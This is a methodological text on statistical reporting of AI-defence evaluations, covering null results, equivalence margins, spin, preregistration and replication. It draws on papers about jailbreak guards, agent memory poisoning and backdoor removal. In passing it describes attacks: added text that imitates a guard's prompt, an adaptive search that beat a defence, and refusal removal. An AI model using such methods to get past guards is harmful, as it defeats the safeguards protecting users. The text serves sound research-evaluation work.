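Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, object to calling a medical trial "negative" when its *p*-value is above 0.05. The word implies that the trial showed that the treatments do not differ, whereas usually it only failed to find evidence of a difference.

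How informative a non-significant result is depends on the study's power, which in the example was only about 47% for a true fall of 8 points. Altman and Bland describe a much worse case, a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding. The trial was calculated to need 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave it a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference it was looking for existed. Its investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 points. Altman and Bland's later letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004), criticises a trial report that called an operation to prevent ear infections "not effective" when its interval allowed for an 18-point reduction in risk.

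This mistake can lead people to overlook a treatment that works. An overview of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%, but only five of the trials were significant on their own. According to Altman and Bland, doctors were therefore slow to recognise the drugs' value. A defence that modestly reduces attacks could be overlooked in the same way if several laboratories each tested it on 100 prompts and wrote "no effect". If they publish their counts, somebody can combine them, provided the attacks and judges are similar enough. Without the counts, a second null result adds little because, as Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Replication of null results*, two studies can almost always agree in finding nothing significant if both are small enough.

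Some non-significant results, however, are strong evidence against a useful effect. For trials whose main result was not significant, Gayet-Ageron (2023) compares how well the data fitted no effect and how well they fitted the effect the investigators had originally hoped for. In 69% of cases the data favoured no effect by a factor of more than ten, and in 52% by a factor of more than a hundred. The phrase "not significant" does not distinguish these trials from the one on internal bleeding. The 24-to-16 result is clearly not strong evidence against a useful effect. If the laboratory had hoped for a fall of 12 points, the same comparison would favour that hypothesis over no effect by about four to one.

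### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero. A study can, however, reject every effect large enough to matter, and Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the standard way of doing it. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a *margin* Δ, the smallest difference worth caring about. The *two one-sided tests* procedure then tests the measured fall *d* against both ends of the range from −Δ to Δ. At the 5% level, the researcher can claim equivalence if

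$$\frac{d-\Delta}{\text{SE}}\leq-1.645\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d+\Delta}{\text{SE}}\geq 1.645 .$$

The first condition rejects a fall of Δ or more, and the second a rise of Δ or more. Both hold exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at its own end.

With a margin of 5 points, the 24-to-16 result doesn't support a claim of "no meaningful difference". Its 90% interval runs from 1.1 to 14.9 points, so the laboratory can't rule out a fall that would matter. Suppose that in a larger test on 1,000 prompts, the attack succeeds 240 times without the defence and 235 times with it, because the defence stops 60 attacks but lets in 55 new ones. The measured fall is 0.5 points, with a standard error of 1.07 and a 90% interval from −1.3 to 2.3. If the laboratory had set a margin of 3 points beforehand, it could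 write that the defence makes "no meaningful difference" to this attack.

Such claims need a lot of data. Suppose the defence truly has no effect and 18% of prompts change, half in each direction. Adapting Lakens's approximation to this case, the number of paired prompts that gives an 80% chance of showing equivalence is

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\times0.18}{\Delta^2},$$

or about 620 for a margin of 5 points and 1,700 for a margin of 3.

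Choosing the margin is the hard part. Lakens proposes that psychologists who have no theoretical or practical basis for one should use the smallest effect their study had enough power to detect. This is a poor rule for small tests of defences. With 100 prompts, it gives a margin of about 12 points, which is as large as the fall produced by a defence that halves the success rate from 24% to 12%. It makes more sense to base the margin on the defence's drawbacks. If a filter blocks some legitimate requests, its operator can say how large a fall in successful attacks would make up for that. The laboratory has to record the margin before the test, because anyone who has seen the interval can pick a margin just outside it.

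Lakens notes that a researcher can also test against only one end of the range. This suits the common claim that a defence does no harm to ordinary use, because only a loss matters there. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tested a system that checks each tool action before an AI agent takes it. They state in the abstract that the agent's usefulness falls by at most three points. That bound is based on the largest drop they measured, 2.92 points, and not on the limit of an interval, so the true loss could be larger. In a separate experiment on a subset of cases, the share of tasks completed on one benchmark fell from 66.7% to 33.3%, and they acknowledge that the three-point bound does not hold on that subset. A safer sentence for the abstract would have been "The largest drop we measured on the full benchmarks was 2.9 points."

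### Wording for four kinds of result

Lakens combines the ordinary test with the equivalence test to sort results by whether they differ from zero and whether they lie within the margin. For a small study, it helps to separate undetermined results that rule out any noticeable harm from those that rule out almost nothing. In the table, X is the defence, A the attack and M the model. The last row is a test on 20 prompts in which X stopped three attacks and let in one. Its interval is only a rough approximation.

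| Result, with 95% interval for the fall | Title | Abstract | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gain: 24 to 16 of 100, no new successes (2.7 to 13.3 points) | X reduces the success of A on M | Counts, difference and interval | X lowers A's success rate on requests like these, by roughly 3 to 13 points |
| Unconfirmed gain: 24 to 16 of 100, five new successes (−0.2 to 16.2) | A test of X against A | The same, plus "compatible with no effect and with a fall of 16 points" | Whether X helps against A remains open |
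| Precise null: 240 to 235 of 1,000, margin of 3 points set beforehand (−1.6 to 2.6) | X makes no meaningful difference to A on M | The same, plus the margin and the reason for it | Any effect of X on A's success rate is probably below 3 points |
| Too little data: 5 to 3 of 20 (−9 to 29) | A pilot test of X | Counts and interval, plus "too few prompts to show whether X helps or harms" | No conclusion about X's effect; say what the pilot taught about running the test |

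The first two rows have the same totals, so the abstract should also report how many attacks the defence stopped and how many it let in.

Very large tests can also produce a gain that is confirmed but trivial. On 10,000 prompts like those in the third row, a fall of 1 point would have an interval of about 0.3 to 1.7 points. The defence would almost certainly help, but too little to matter to a laboratory with a 3-point margin. The title should then give the size of the gain or leave the gain out.

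In *PACE*, Li and colleagues removed parts of their system and found that several reduced versions resisted attacks as well as the full one. They write that the full combination "has no demonstrated unique security benefit", without claiming that the extra parts are useless. This caution is justified because the reduced versions had already brought many of the attack success rates to zero, so the experiment could hardly have shown a further benefit even if one existed.

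Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, tested five defences for agents that keep a long-term memory, which attackers try to corrupt. Compared with no defence, the average attack success rate on one model changed by between 0 and −8.2 points. Pan and colleagues call these averages "descriptive summaries" and not estimates of the risk in real use. That disclaims a wider claim, but it leaves open whether chance could explain the smaller changes, and the table of results gives no intervals for them. (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues are more direct about chance in their jailbreak benchmark, where they decline to claim statistical significance.)

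Elsewhere in *MemForm*, Pan and colleagues write more loosely that a keyword filter and a second defence "provide limited mitigation". The success rates for all five kinds of attack were the same with the keyword filter as with no defence, so "no measured mitigation" would be accurate for the filter. Pan and colleagues rightly qualify the largest average reduction, 8.2 points. Nearly all of it comes from one kind of attack, whose success rate fell from 56.8% to 21.4%, while the rate for another rose by a point.

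### How trying many variants produces false gains

Suppose a laboratory tries ten versions of a filter, none of which works. If each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\% .$$

An ordinary two-sided test splits its 5% false-positive rate between apparent improvements and apparent deteriorations. If the laboratory counts only improvements, the chance of at least one false success is about 22%. The chance is usually lower still when the tests share the same prompts and undefended run, because they are then not independent. It remains well above the rate a reader would assume from a paper that mentions only the winning version.

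Reporting only the best of several versions also exaggerates the size of the gain. With a standard error of 4.17 points, as in the example, the best of ten independent versions that have no real effect will on average appear to reduce attack success by about 6.4 points. If a laboratory tried ten versions and reports the 8-point fall of the best one, that fall is little more than chance alone would produce on average.

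The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the ten versions then has to reach *p* < 0.005, which keeps the chance of any false success below 5%. Meeting this threshold requires a large gain. If 18 prompts change, the split has to be at least 16 to 2, a net fall of 14 points. A laboratory with enough prompts can avoid the stricter threshold by choosing the best version on one set and testing it once on a fresh set. Either way, the paper should give the number of versions tried, as in "the best of ten versions, chosen on separate prompts".

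The same error is easy to make with large tables of results. Li and colleagues report that their system had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons, tied for lowest in 14 and did worse than a rival in three. A useless defence would be very unlikely to win so often, even allowing for the models and tasks that many of the comparisons share. But the overall count doesn't confirm the gain in any particular comparison, so a sentence about one comparison needs the interval for that comparison.

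### Why confirmed gains from small studies are too large

A laboratory that runs only one test of one defence can still overstate the gain if people hear about the result only when it is significant. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, measure this overstatement with the *exaggeration ratio*, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect.

Suppose the defence truly reduces attack success by 4 points and the standard error is 4.17. A measured fall must exceed 1.96 × 4.17, or about 8.2 points, to be significant, so any significant fall in a study of this size will be more than double the true fall. About 16% of such studies will reach significance, and their estimates will average about 10 points, about two and a half times the true fall.

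The next table repeats the calculation for other true effects. It keeps the standard error fixed, so its third row differs slightly from the earlier power estimate of 47%.

| True fall | Chance of a significant result | Average size of the significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 8% | 10 points |
| 4 points | 16% | 10 points |
| 8 points | 48% | 11 points |
| 12 points | 82% | 13 points |

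The last column hardly changes between the first row and the third, so a significant fall of 10 or 11 points in a test of this size barely helps distinguish a true fall of 2 points from one of 8. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power drops below about 50%. At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12. Below 10%, a significant result also has a real chance of being in the wrong direction.

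One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a survey of 2,972 Americans in which the most attractive parents had girls 56% of the time, against 48% for other parents, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.015). They found that other factors change the proportion of girls by about 1 percentage point, so they expected any real effect of attractiveness to be smaller. Even if the true difference were a full point, a significant result from this survey would have a 19% chance of pointing the wrong way and would overstate the difference about eightfold on average.

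The calculation needs a plausible true effect from outside the study, because the measured 8 points may already be inflated. For defences, the natural source is the effect of similar methods under comparable attacks. In *MemForm*, for instance, the second most effective of the five defences lowered the average by 4.5 points, so assuming a true effect of 4 points is not pessimistic for a defence of that kind. Planning a follow-up requires the same caution, because a paired study with 80% power needs about 880 prompts if the true fall is 4 points, compared with 219 if it is 8.

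The exaggeration comes from selecting significant results for publication, not from the test itself. If laboratories published all their results, the average would be 4 points. This selection seems to be strong in medicine. Ioannidis (2019) reports that, among biomedical abstracts from 1990 to 2015 that gave *p*-values, 96% had values of 0.05 or less.

Gelman (2016) recommends the method to others but says that he would not typically use it himself, because he doesn't want to summarise results by their significance. Lakens (2025) found this surprising, since the 2014 article urges researchers to do the calculations both before and after collecting data. But Gelman's position is consistent, because the exaggeration ratio describes what happens to results that pass a significance filter, so it is most useful to someone reading a literature in which others have applied one.

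### Spin in the abstract

A paper can give the right interval in its results section and still mislead readers through its title and abstract. Medical researchers call this *spin*, which they define as reporting, whatever its motive, that stresses a treatment's benefits or distracts from the main result when the difference in the main outcome was not significant.

In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), Boutron and colleagues measured how often trial reports make nonsignificant results look favourable. Of 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006, 72 had a clearly identified main outcome that was not statistically significant. Two readers examined each of these 72 reports using a standard form.

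| Part of the report | Reports with spin |
|---|---|
| Title | 18% |
| Results in the abstract | 38% |
| Conclusions in the abstract | 58% |
| Results in the main text | 29% |
| Discussion in the main text | 43% |
| Conclusions in the main text | 50% |

Spin was more frequent in the abstract than in the matching parts of the main text, and most frequent in the abstract's conclusions. In 24% of the reports, those conclusions dealt only with the treatment's effectiveness. With 72 reports, the figures are uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. They also describe medicine in 2006, so they don't show how often spin occurs in papers on AI defences. Spin may be harder to detect in a defence paper that reports many attacks and models without naming a main outcome, because the abstract can lead with whichever comparison came out best.

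Spin can influence experts too. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes a later experiment by Boutron and colleagues with 300 clinicians, including trial investigators and people who had written trial reports. Half read an abstract that had been rewritten to contain spin, from a cancer trial whose main result was not significant. The other half read an abstract without spin. Those who read the spun version rated the treatment as more beneficial. The clinicians were assigned to the versions at random, so the wording probably caused the difference.

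An abstract for the 24-to-16 result could contain spin even if every number in it were correct. One example would be saying "our defence stopped 13 of 24 successful attacks" and leaving out the five new successes. Another would be skipping the unconfirmed comparison and reporting a large fall for one category of ten prompts.

### Should papers stop using the word "significant"?

Amrhein, Greenland and McShane (2019), in *Scientists rise up against statistical significance*, called for an end both to hyped claims and to the dismissal of effects that might be crucial. More than 800 people signed it. Amrhein and colleagues want authors to discuss the lower and upper limits of their intervals, give exact *p*-values such as 0.021 or 0.13, and stop marking results with stars. They also want researchers and journals to stop using thresholds to decide which results to interpret or publish. Wasserstein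 (2019) adds that people hopelessly confuse the technical meaning of "significant" with the everyday one. For example, a "significant improvement" in attack resistance sounds large, but it may be only one percentage point when measured on 10,000 prompts.

The example shows how arbitrary the significance threshold can be. If one of the five new successes had failed, the split would have been 13 to 4 instead of 13 to 5, and McNemar's exact *p* would have been 0.049 instead of 0.096. One different reply from a chat model would have changed the result from "not significant" to "significant", although the evidence would have been almost the same.

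Ioannidis (2019) defends thresholds in *The Importance of Predefined Rules and Prespecified Statistical Analyses*, where he argues that science needs some filter to tell signal from noise and that researchers should fix its rules in advance. Mayo (2019) agrees with a charge that giving up prespecified thresholds "may give bias a free pass". If a researcher has not committed to a threshold, no result counts as a failure, so any result can be presented as encouraging. Boutron's study gives this argument some support. The researchers could recognise spin only because each trial's main outcome had missed a fixed threshold.

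The defenders also deny that the misuse of "not significant" is a reason to abandon the test. *Statistical significance and its critics* points out that a rule that read every non-significant result as proof of no effect would very often miss real effects. The theory of significance tests itself shows this, so the defenders' remedy is to teach the theory properly. Critics reply that researchers have had a century to learn it. Amrhein, Gelman and colleagues (2019) answered Ioannidis directly in *Abandoning statistical significance is both sensible and practical*. Critics argue that a research report seldom has to make a decision, and that when somebody does, costs and benefits are a better guide than a cut-off.

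The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Mayo also wants researchers to report the exact *p*-value, and she rejects using a rigid 0.05 threshold for every purpose. Both sides could accept the model sentence for the 24-to-16 result, which gives the interval and doesn't use the word "significant". But the label "unconfirmed gain" still relies on much the same threshold, because it depends on whether a 95% interval includes zero. Amrhein and colleagues would object to sorting results into table rows this way.

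According to *(Excerpts from) 'P-Value Thresholds'* (2019), the *New England Journal of Medicine* took a middle course in its 2019 guidelines, limiting p-value thresholds to analyses whose plan specified how to control false alarms. This rule suits small tests of defences well. A laboratory that named one main comparison and its margin before the test can use a threshold to decide whether "reduces" belongs in the title. For comparisons with other models, categories or variants, it can report the counts and intervals without verdicts.

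## What does fixing the analysis in advance add?

When a laboratory says it chose its main comparison before the test, readers have to take its word for it. *Preregistration* means recording the hypotheses, the analysis and the decision rules before seeing the results, so that others can compare the plan with the paper. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues point out in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) that readers can then see which parts of an analysis the researchers planned and which they decided on later. Readers may also learn of null results that never reached the paper.

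One of their examples, predicting how widely a social media post will spread, shows how much such decisions matter. With the same data and type of model, a researcher can report almost 100% accuracy by predicting whether a post gets at least 10 re-posts, because few posts get that many, but can explain only about 35% of the variation when predicting the number of re-posts. Someone testing a defence can similarly choose, for example, whether to count successes per request or per reply.

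### A plan for one filter

Suppose the 24-to-16 result came from a pilot test of a filter, and the laboratory now wants to know whether the fall is real. Its plan could look like this:

| Entry | What the laboratory writes | What the entry prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Attack A succeeds on fewer requests to model M with the filter than without it | Moving the claim to whichever attack or model came out best |
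| Prompt set | 220 requests drawn at random from a named list, none of them used in the pilot | Dropping requests that beat the filter |
| Attack budget | The pilot's settings, with the same number of attempts per request on both systems | Attacking the defended system less hard |
| Judge | A named version of a language model with fixed instructions | Switching to a judge that favours the filter |
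| Primary measure | The paired difference in the share of requests with at least one success | Picking the best of several measures |
| Stopping rule | Run all 220 requests on both systems before looking at any totals | Stopping at a lucky moment |
| Failure | The 90% interval for the fall lies entirely below 5 points | Calling every result encouraging |

With 220 requests, the evaluation has about 80% power to detect a true fall of 8 points. The stopping rule matters because repeated looks at the data make false alarms more likely. A laboratory that runs the usual large-sample test after each fifth of the prompts, and stops as soon as *p* drops below 0.05, raises its chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

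The plan also needs a criterion for success, which here is a 95% interval entirely above zero. A result that meets neither the success nor the failure criterion leaves the question open. The laboratory can calculate beforehand how likely the study is to settle it. If 18% of outcomes change, as in the pilot, the 90% interval will extend about 4.7 points either way, so the filter can meet the failure criterion only if the measured fall is 0.3 points or less. A filter with no effect would meet it only about half the time. If the laboratory finds this unacceptable, it can add prompts before the study starts.

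Registering a bad analysis plan in advance doesn't make it better. Huang and colleagues' comparison of 392 attempts with a single attempt would have been just as misleading if they had registered it.

### Private files, public registrations and registered reports

The weakest form of preregistration is a dated file that the laboratory keeps itself. It helps keep the researchers from misremembering their plan, but readers have to trust that the date is correct and that no second file with a different plan exists.

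Public registries such as OSF and AsPredicted put an independent time stamp on the plan. According to Hofman and colleagues, authors can publish the plan at once or keep it private until they are ready. Publishing at once lets outsiders notice if a registered study never appears. A laboratory that doesn't want to reveal a working attack could instead publish a cryptographic hash of its plan, a short code that would no longer match the file if anyone changed it.

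In a *registered report*, reviewers assess the plan and the journal accepts the paper before the results exist. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, argue for registered reports in language technology and list questions for different kinds of study. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) notes that discussions of preregistration often leave unclear whether the plan is reviewed. Review of the plan matters a lot for a study of a defence, because a reviewer can object that the attack is too weak while there is still time to replace it.

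Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, fixed their analysis in advance in a dated file that they hosted themselves. They study methods for removing *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants by tampering with training data. A standard benchmark measures how much accuracy a model loses during removal, and for some attacks this loss is negative, as if the removal had improved the model. Xu and colleagues traced this to the benchmark's training schedule for those attacks. To test the explanation, they swapped the schedules of two attacks, WaNet and BadNets, and applied the removal methods to models trained with almost no tampered data. The average accuracy loss changed from −1.84 to +0.78 points with WaNet's training recipe, and from +0.50 to −2.08 with BadNets's.

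The researchers registered the two swapped combinations before running them, and they disclose that they already knew the results for the two original ones, so only the swapped half could test a prediction. They also record predictions that failed. Readers can't verify when the registration file was written, but this matters less than usual because they can easily check the effect by rerunning the experiment. The cost followed the schedule in 131 of 132 combinations of seed and removal method.

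### What the word "confirmed" conveys

A *confirmatory* run tests a hypothesis the researchers fixed beforehand, and an *exploratory* run looks for hypotheses worth testing. Kanwat (2026) labels each experiment in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* as one or the other. The paper concerns *guards*, small models that screen text before a larger system acts on it. An attacker adds text that imitates the guard's prompt, so the guard assesses a harmless sentence instead of the harmful request. The defence combines extra training with special markers around the untrusted text.

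Kanwat froze one protocol for the first experiments on the attack and another for the benchmark and the defence. An appendix lists 23 registered items and their outcomes. Eleven predictions were confirmed and four were refuted. One item made no prediction, and the rest were inconclusive, partly supported or not properly tested.

One of the eleven predictions was that a guard with only the training would let through more attacks than one with both the training and the markers. The difference was 0.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 1.5 and a one-sided *p*-value of 0.04. Kanwat describes the result as "confirmed by the pre-registered criterion, with an effect under one point".

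The label "confirmed" is correct, since the result met a criterion chosen in advance. The pilot result of 24 to 16 would also have qualified for it under a registered one-sided test. But a reader who sees only the label will probably assume that the markers help noticeably, whereas Kanwat concludes that they add little once the guard has had the training. A criterion with a minimum size, such as "at least 5 points", would have kept the label consistent with that conclusion.

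The interval also leaves out variation between training runs. Kanwat trained the guard without markers twice, and the two versions let through 0.8% and 1.6% of attacks, a difference about as large as the claimed effect. Kanwat trained the guard with markers only once, although the plan had called for three runs.

Kanwat also predicted that the full defence would change the share of harmless texts that the guard wrongly flags by no more than 2 points. On one of the three test sets the measured change was exactly zero, but the interval ran from −3.0 to +3.0 points. Kanwat had registered that the whole interval must lie within the limit, so the prediction counts as "not confirmed". Yet a difference of only 0.7 points confirmed that the markers help. Readers need to know the criteria to understand these verdicts.

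Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, judged similar results less strictly. He tested a defence meant to make open-weight models answer hazardous requests unreliably if someone removes their refusals. One registered criterion allowed a model's rate of denying harmless requests to rise by at most 10 points. Two models passed with a rise of 8.5 points, although their intervals extended to just over 11. Russinovich discloses this, but neither model would have passed under Kanwat's rule. A plan should therefore specify whether the measured value or the whole interval has to meet the limit.

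### A failed model and the headline range

The main pass mark in *Fool's Gold* required at least 40% of the attacked model's answers to contain an error serious enough to make them fail. Seven of the eight models passed. The eighth, Qwen3.5-9B, reached 20.2%, only 6.6 percentage points more than the same model without the defence.

Without a registered pass mark, Russinovich could easily have dropped this model or described its result as a modest success. Instead, Russinovich reports the failure and states in the abstract that seven of eight models passed. The range given there, 51% to 90% "across these models", covers only the seven that passed. With all eight, the range would be 20% to 90%, and the gain over undefended models would be about 7 to 84 points instead of 27 to 84.

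A pass mark is a good way to decide which models count as successes, but a summary of the effect should include the failures too. If they are left out, the reported range can't start below the pass mark, however badly the method did on them. Someone who wants to apply the defence to a new model needs the full range, because nobody knows beforehand whether that model will pass.

The 40% mark also has a weakness, because one model, gpt-oss-20b, exceeded it even without the defence, making serious errors in 45.2% of its answers. The protocol included separate checks on the undefended models, and Russinovich says that for this model the difference between the defended and undefended versions is more informative. It would have been simpler to register the pass mark as a difference.

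### Letting the attacker improvise

Nobody can write down in advance everything an adaptive attacker will try. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) mentions two ways around the general problem: registering the tuning procedure instead of its outcome, or running preliminary experiments first.

An evaluation of a defence can combine unrestricted exploration with a test fixed in advance. Before anyone attacks, the laboratory divides its requests into two sets, keeping different wordings of the same request in the same set. Attackers then work on the first set with no restrictions. When they have finished, the laboratory freezes the attack, the budget and the judge, and runs everything once on the second set, with and without the defence. The frozen attack can be a fixed text or a search that adapts to each request, as long as the search rules stay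 the same. If people carry out the attack, the laboratory can fix in advance how many take part, how long they have and what they know about the defence.

Kanwat's first study fixed its analysis in advance. The confirmatory run used 100 requests that no earlier run had touched, and the guard flagged 75 of them when there was no attack. The frozen attack got all 75 past the guard, so the 95% interval for its success rate is 95% to 100%.

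Fresh prompts matter because results on the prompts that guided development tend to be too good. Russinovich chose the final version of each model partly by its score on a validation set, and the abstract's figures come from that set. For gpt-oss-20b, the gain was 27.4 points on the validation set but 13.5 points on 100 untouched prompts. Chance may explain some of the drop, since the validation result was imprecise, but the lower figure is the better estimate. Test data can also easily end up in the training data by accident. In some of Kanwat's runs, the training data included 380 of the 500 harmless texts in one test set, so Kanwat doesn't treat those scores as an independent test.

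A developer can fix a weak attack in advance and easily confirm the prediction that a defence will resist it. Kanwat registered the prediction that a search through 654 forms of the attack, plus some random variations, would beat the full defence on at most 20% of requests. The search succeeded on 4 of 50, which confirmed the prediction. The most important finding about the defence came from a second search, which was not in the original plan. Kanwat added it after a first round of test results and registered no prediction for it. This search kept adjusting the added text according to the guard's score, and it succeeded on 34 of the same 50 requests.

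Russinovich guarded against weak attacks with an acceptance test. Before he looked at how well the defence had worked, he required the attack to leave the model refusing at most 20% of harmful requests without ruining its answers. If the attack failed this test, he searched for a stronger attack and gave the defence no credit. This is a good rule for a small laboratory to copy, but it isn't sufficient. Both of Kanwat's searches beat the *undefended* guard on all 50 requests, so both would have passed such a test.

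A valid break shows that a defence can fail, even if the attack was improvised and unregistered. Preregistration helps more with claims about how often a particular attack succeeds and how much the defence changes that, because a registered run on fresh prompts gives a fair estimate of both.

### The workshops of 2020 and 2021

Machine learning researchers have tried registered reports at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. In *The pre-registration experiment*, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) proposed the format because existing incentives reward beating the best previous score. Authors submitted a proposal without results and ran the experiments after reviewers had accepted it. According to *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, a copy of the 2021 workshop's website, a second review then checked that the authors had made a good-faith attempt to carry out their plan.

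PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* contains 23 papers with results. Judging by their titles, two are about robustness. The 2021 workshop accepted ten proposals. The organisers summarised the positive and negative results of earlier years in a talk, but its listing, NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021), gives no numbers. The workshops show that authors will complete studies under this format, but showing that the results were more reliable would require a comparison with papers reviewed in the ordinary way.

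Hofman and colleagues offer some weak evidence that fixing the analysis in advance can prevent biased estimates. They asked machine learning researchers to use a registration form in an example prediction task, and concluded that several participants might have produced biased estimates without the form.

### Cost, timestamps and rigidity

Registered reports are slow. Proposals for the 2021 workshop were due in September and results the following May, and a developer may replace the model under test in that time. A plan like the one for the filter fits on a page and doesn't delay the evaluation. Its main drawback is that it requires fresh prompts, and good ones are scarce.

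A timestamp, even from an independent registry, shows only that a plan existed on a certain date, not that the experiment had yet to be run. A clinical trial takes months and leaves records with hospitals, but a tester can attack a model with 100 prompts in an afternoon and register the plan that evening. One remedy is to test on something that did not exist when the plan became public, such as requests that another team writes later or a newly released model. Russinovich did something close to this with Qwen3.8-27B, which came out after he had fixed the training recipe and the test set. On 100 fresh prompts, 52.3% of its answers contained a serious error, compared with 51.1% on the validation set. If he had published the recipe before the model's release, readers could have checked the order of events.

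Researchers can still change a plan after registering it, although critics also worry that it ties them to their early mistakes. Kanwat registered a test with a "harmful" sentence that the guard scored at only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which made the test invalid. Kanwat reported that the test was invalid and ran a separate exploratory comparison with a sentence that the guard did score as harmful. Russinovich likewise writes that "registered" refers to the timing of his rules, "not an immutable protocol", and that he dated his amendments.

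A log of deviations has to record which results the researchers had seen before each change, because a change made after seeing results can undo the purpose of the plan, while one made before any results exist does little harm. Kanwat's log has four entries for the second protocol, one of which records a cut in training data to save computing. The last entry records changes that Kanwat made "with test results in view". Those changes introduced the search that beat the defence and the measure behind the paper's main claim for the defence, a fall in successful attacks from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%. The abstract also discloses that this measure was added after the first test runs, so readers who skip the appendix can still discount the claim accordingly.

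## When does a failed replication count against a defence?

A dated plan lets readers check how a team reached its result, but only further testing can show whether another team would get the same result. If a second team tests a published defence and finds that attacks succeed more often than the paper reported, the team may say that the defence "failed to replicate". That phrase covers at least four findings, some of which damage the original claim much more than others.

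| What the second team finds | The published number | The claim that the defence is robust |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' code does not produce the published number | Nobody can tell where it came from | Has lost its evidence, but could still be true |
| The code produces the number, but other seeds or settings give worse ones | Is one result from a wide range | Fails against an attacker who can retry, but may hold on average |
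| The number holds under the original attack, but a stronger attack within the threat model succeeds | Is correct | Is false, except for the original attack |
| A new implementation gives a worse result | May be correct | Depends on whether the team rebuilt the attack or the defence |

Attackers can write their own software, so a rebuilt attack that succeeds within the threat model counts against the defence even if it differs from the original. But a rebuilt defence that fails may contain a mistake. If a team rebuilds the perplexity filter from its description and sets the threshold too high, more attacks get through, but the result applies only to that team's filter.

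Chance can also explain a disagreement. In the textbook chapter *Replication Studies*, Lakens lists three possible explanations for a replication that finds no significant effect: the replication may have missed a real effect, the original may have been a false alarm, or a difference between the studies that nobody thought important may matter after all. Lakens also cites Sidman's 1960 warning that if researchers deliberately change an experiment and it fails, they must still repeat the original version, because otherwise they can't tell whether their changes caused the failure. A team that tests a defence with new requests, a new judge and a new model all at once has this problem.

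### Two successes in 50, then nine

In an invented example, a paper reports that an attack succeeded on 2 of 50 requests to a defended model, and its abstract claims a success rate below 5%. A second team writes 50 new requests of the same kind, keeps everything else the same, and counts 9 successes.

*Fisher's exact test* checks whether the two samples differ. It takes the 11 successes as given and asks how often a random division of the 100 requests into two halves would split them at least as unevenly as 2 to 9. By symmetry, the answer is twice the probability that the first half gets two or fewer:

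$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{50}{k}\binom{50}{11-k}\Big/\binom{100}{11}\approx 0.051 .$$

This is just above the customary 0.05, so the test does not show that the samples differ. The authors could say that the replication is consistent with their data, and they would be right. (If both teams had used the same 50 requests, McNemar's test would be the right one.)

The replication contradicts the abstract's claim of a rate below 5%. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 9 of 50 runs from about 9% to 31%, which excludes every rate below 5%. If the true rate were 5%, nine or more successes would occur less than once in a thousand such tests. The original data never supported the claim, because the interval for 2 of 50 runs from 0.5% to 14%. The two sets of data are compatible, since rates between 9% and 14% fit both.

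Comparing the two samples is a weak test because the original was so small. If a huge replication established that the true rate was exactly 10%, the original 50 requests would still have had an 11% chance of producing two successes or fewer, so even that replication could not show that the two results conflict. Lakens calls the direct comparison the most intuitive way to claim that a study failed to replicate, but warns that it is often inconclusive.

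Pooling the two samples gives 11 successes in 100, with an interval from about 6% to 19%. This interval also excludes 5%, but the pooled rate is probably too low if the first paper was published partly because its result looked good.

### Could the original study have detected the effect?

The same replication can leave open whether the defence helps at all. Suppose each team also attacked the undefended model with 50 requests and counted 12 successes. The original fall from 12 to 2 is significant (Fisher's *p* is about 0.008). The replication's fall from 12 to 9 is not, but a test this small could easily miss a real benefit.

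Simonsohn (2015), in *Small telescopes*, proposes testing whether the effect in the replication is so small that the original study could hardly have detected it. The replicator works out the effect size that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting, then tests whether the replication's effect is significantly smaller. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, which covers 26 replications, uses a one-sided version of this test at the 5% level.

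For the original comparison, a fall has 33% power when it equals about 1.96 − 0.44 = 1.52 standard errors. Starting from 24%, that is a fall of roughly 12 points. The replication measured 6 points, with a standard error of 8.1, so the upper limit of its one-sided 95% interval is

$$6+1.645\times 8.1\approx 19 \text{ points}.$$

A fall of 12 points is below this limit, so the replication can't rule it out, and Simonsohn would call the result uninformative. If a larger replication with 125 requests in each arm had produced 30 successes without the defence and 29 with it, the limit would have been about 10 points. Simonsohn would call that a failed replication, because any benefit would be too small for the original study to have had a fair chance of detecting it.

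The figure of 125 follows a planning rule from Simonsohn (2013), *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*. A replication needs 2.5 times the original sample to have 80% power for this test. Simonsohn warns against the more common method of planning, which assumes that the published effect is correct. Published effects tend to be too large, so if the original studies had 50% power, replications planned for 80% power actually have about 51%.

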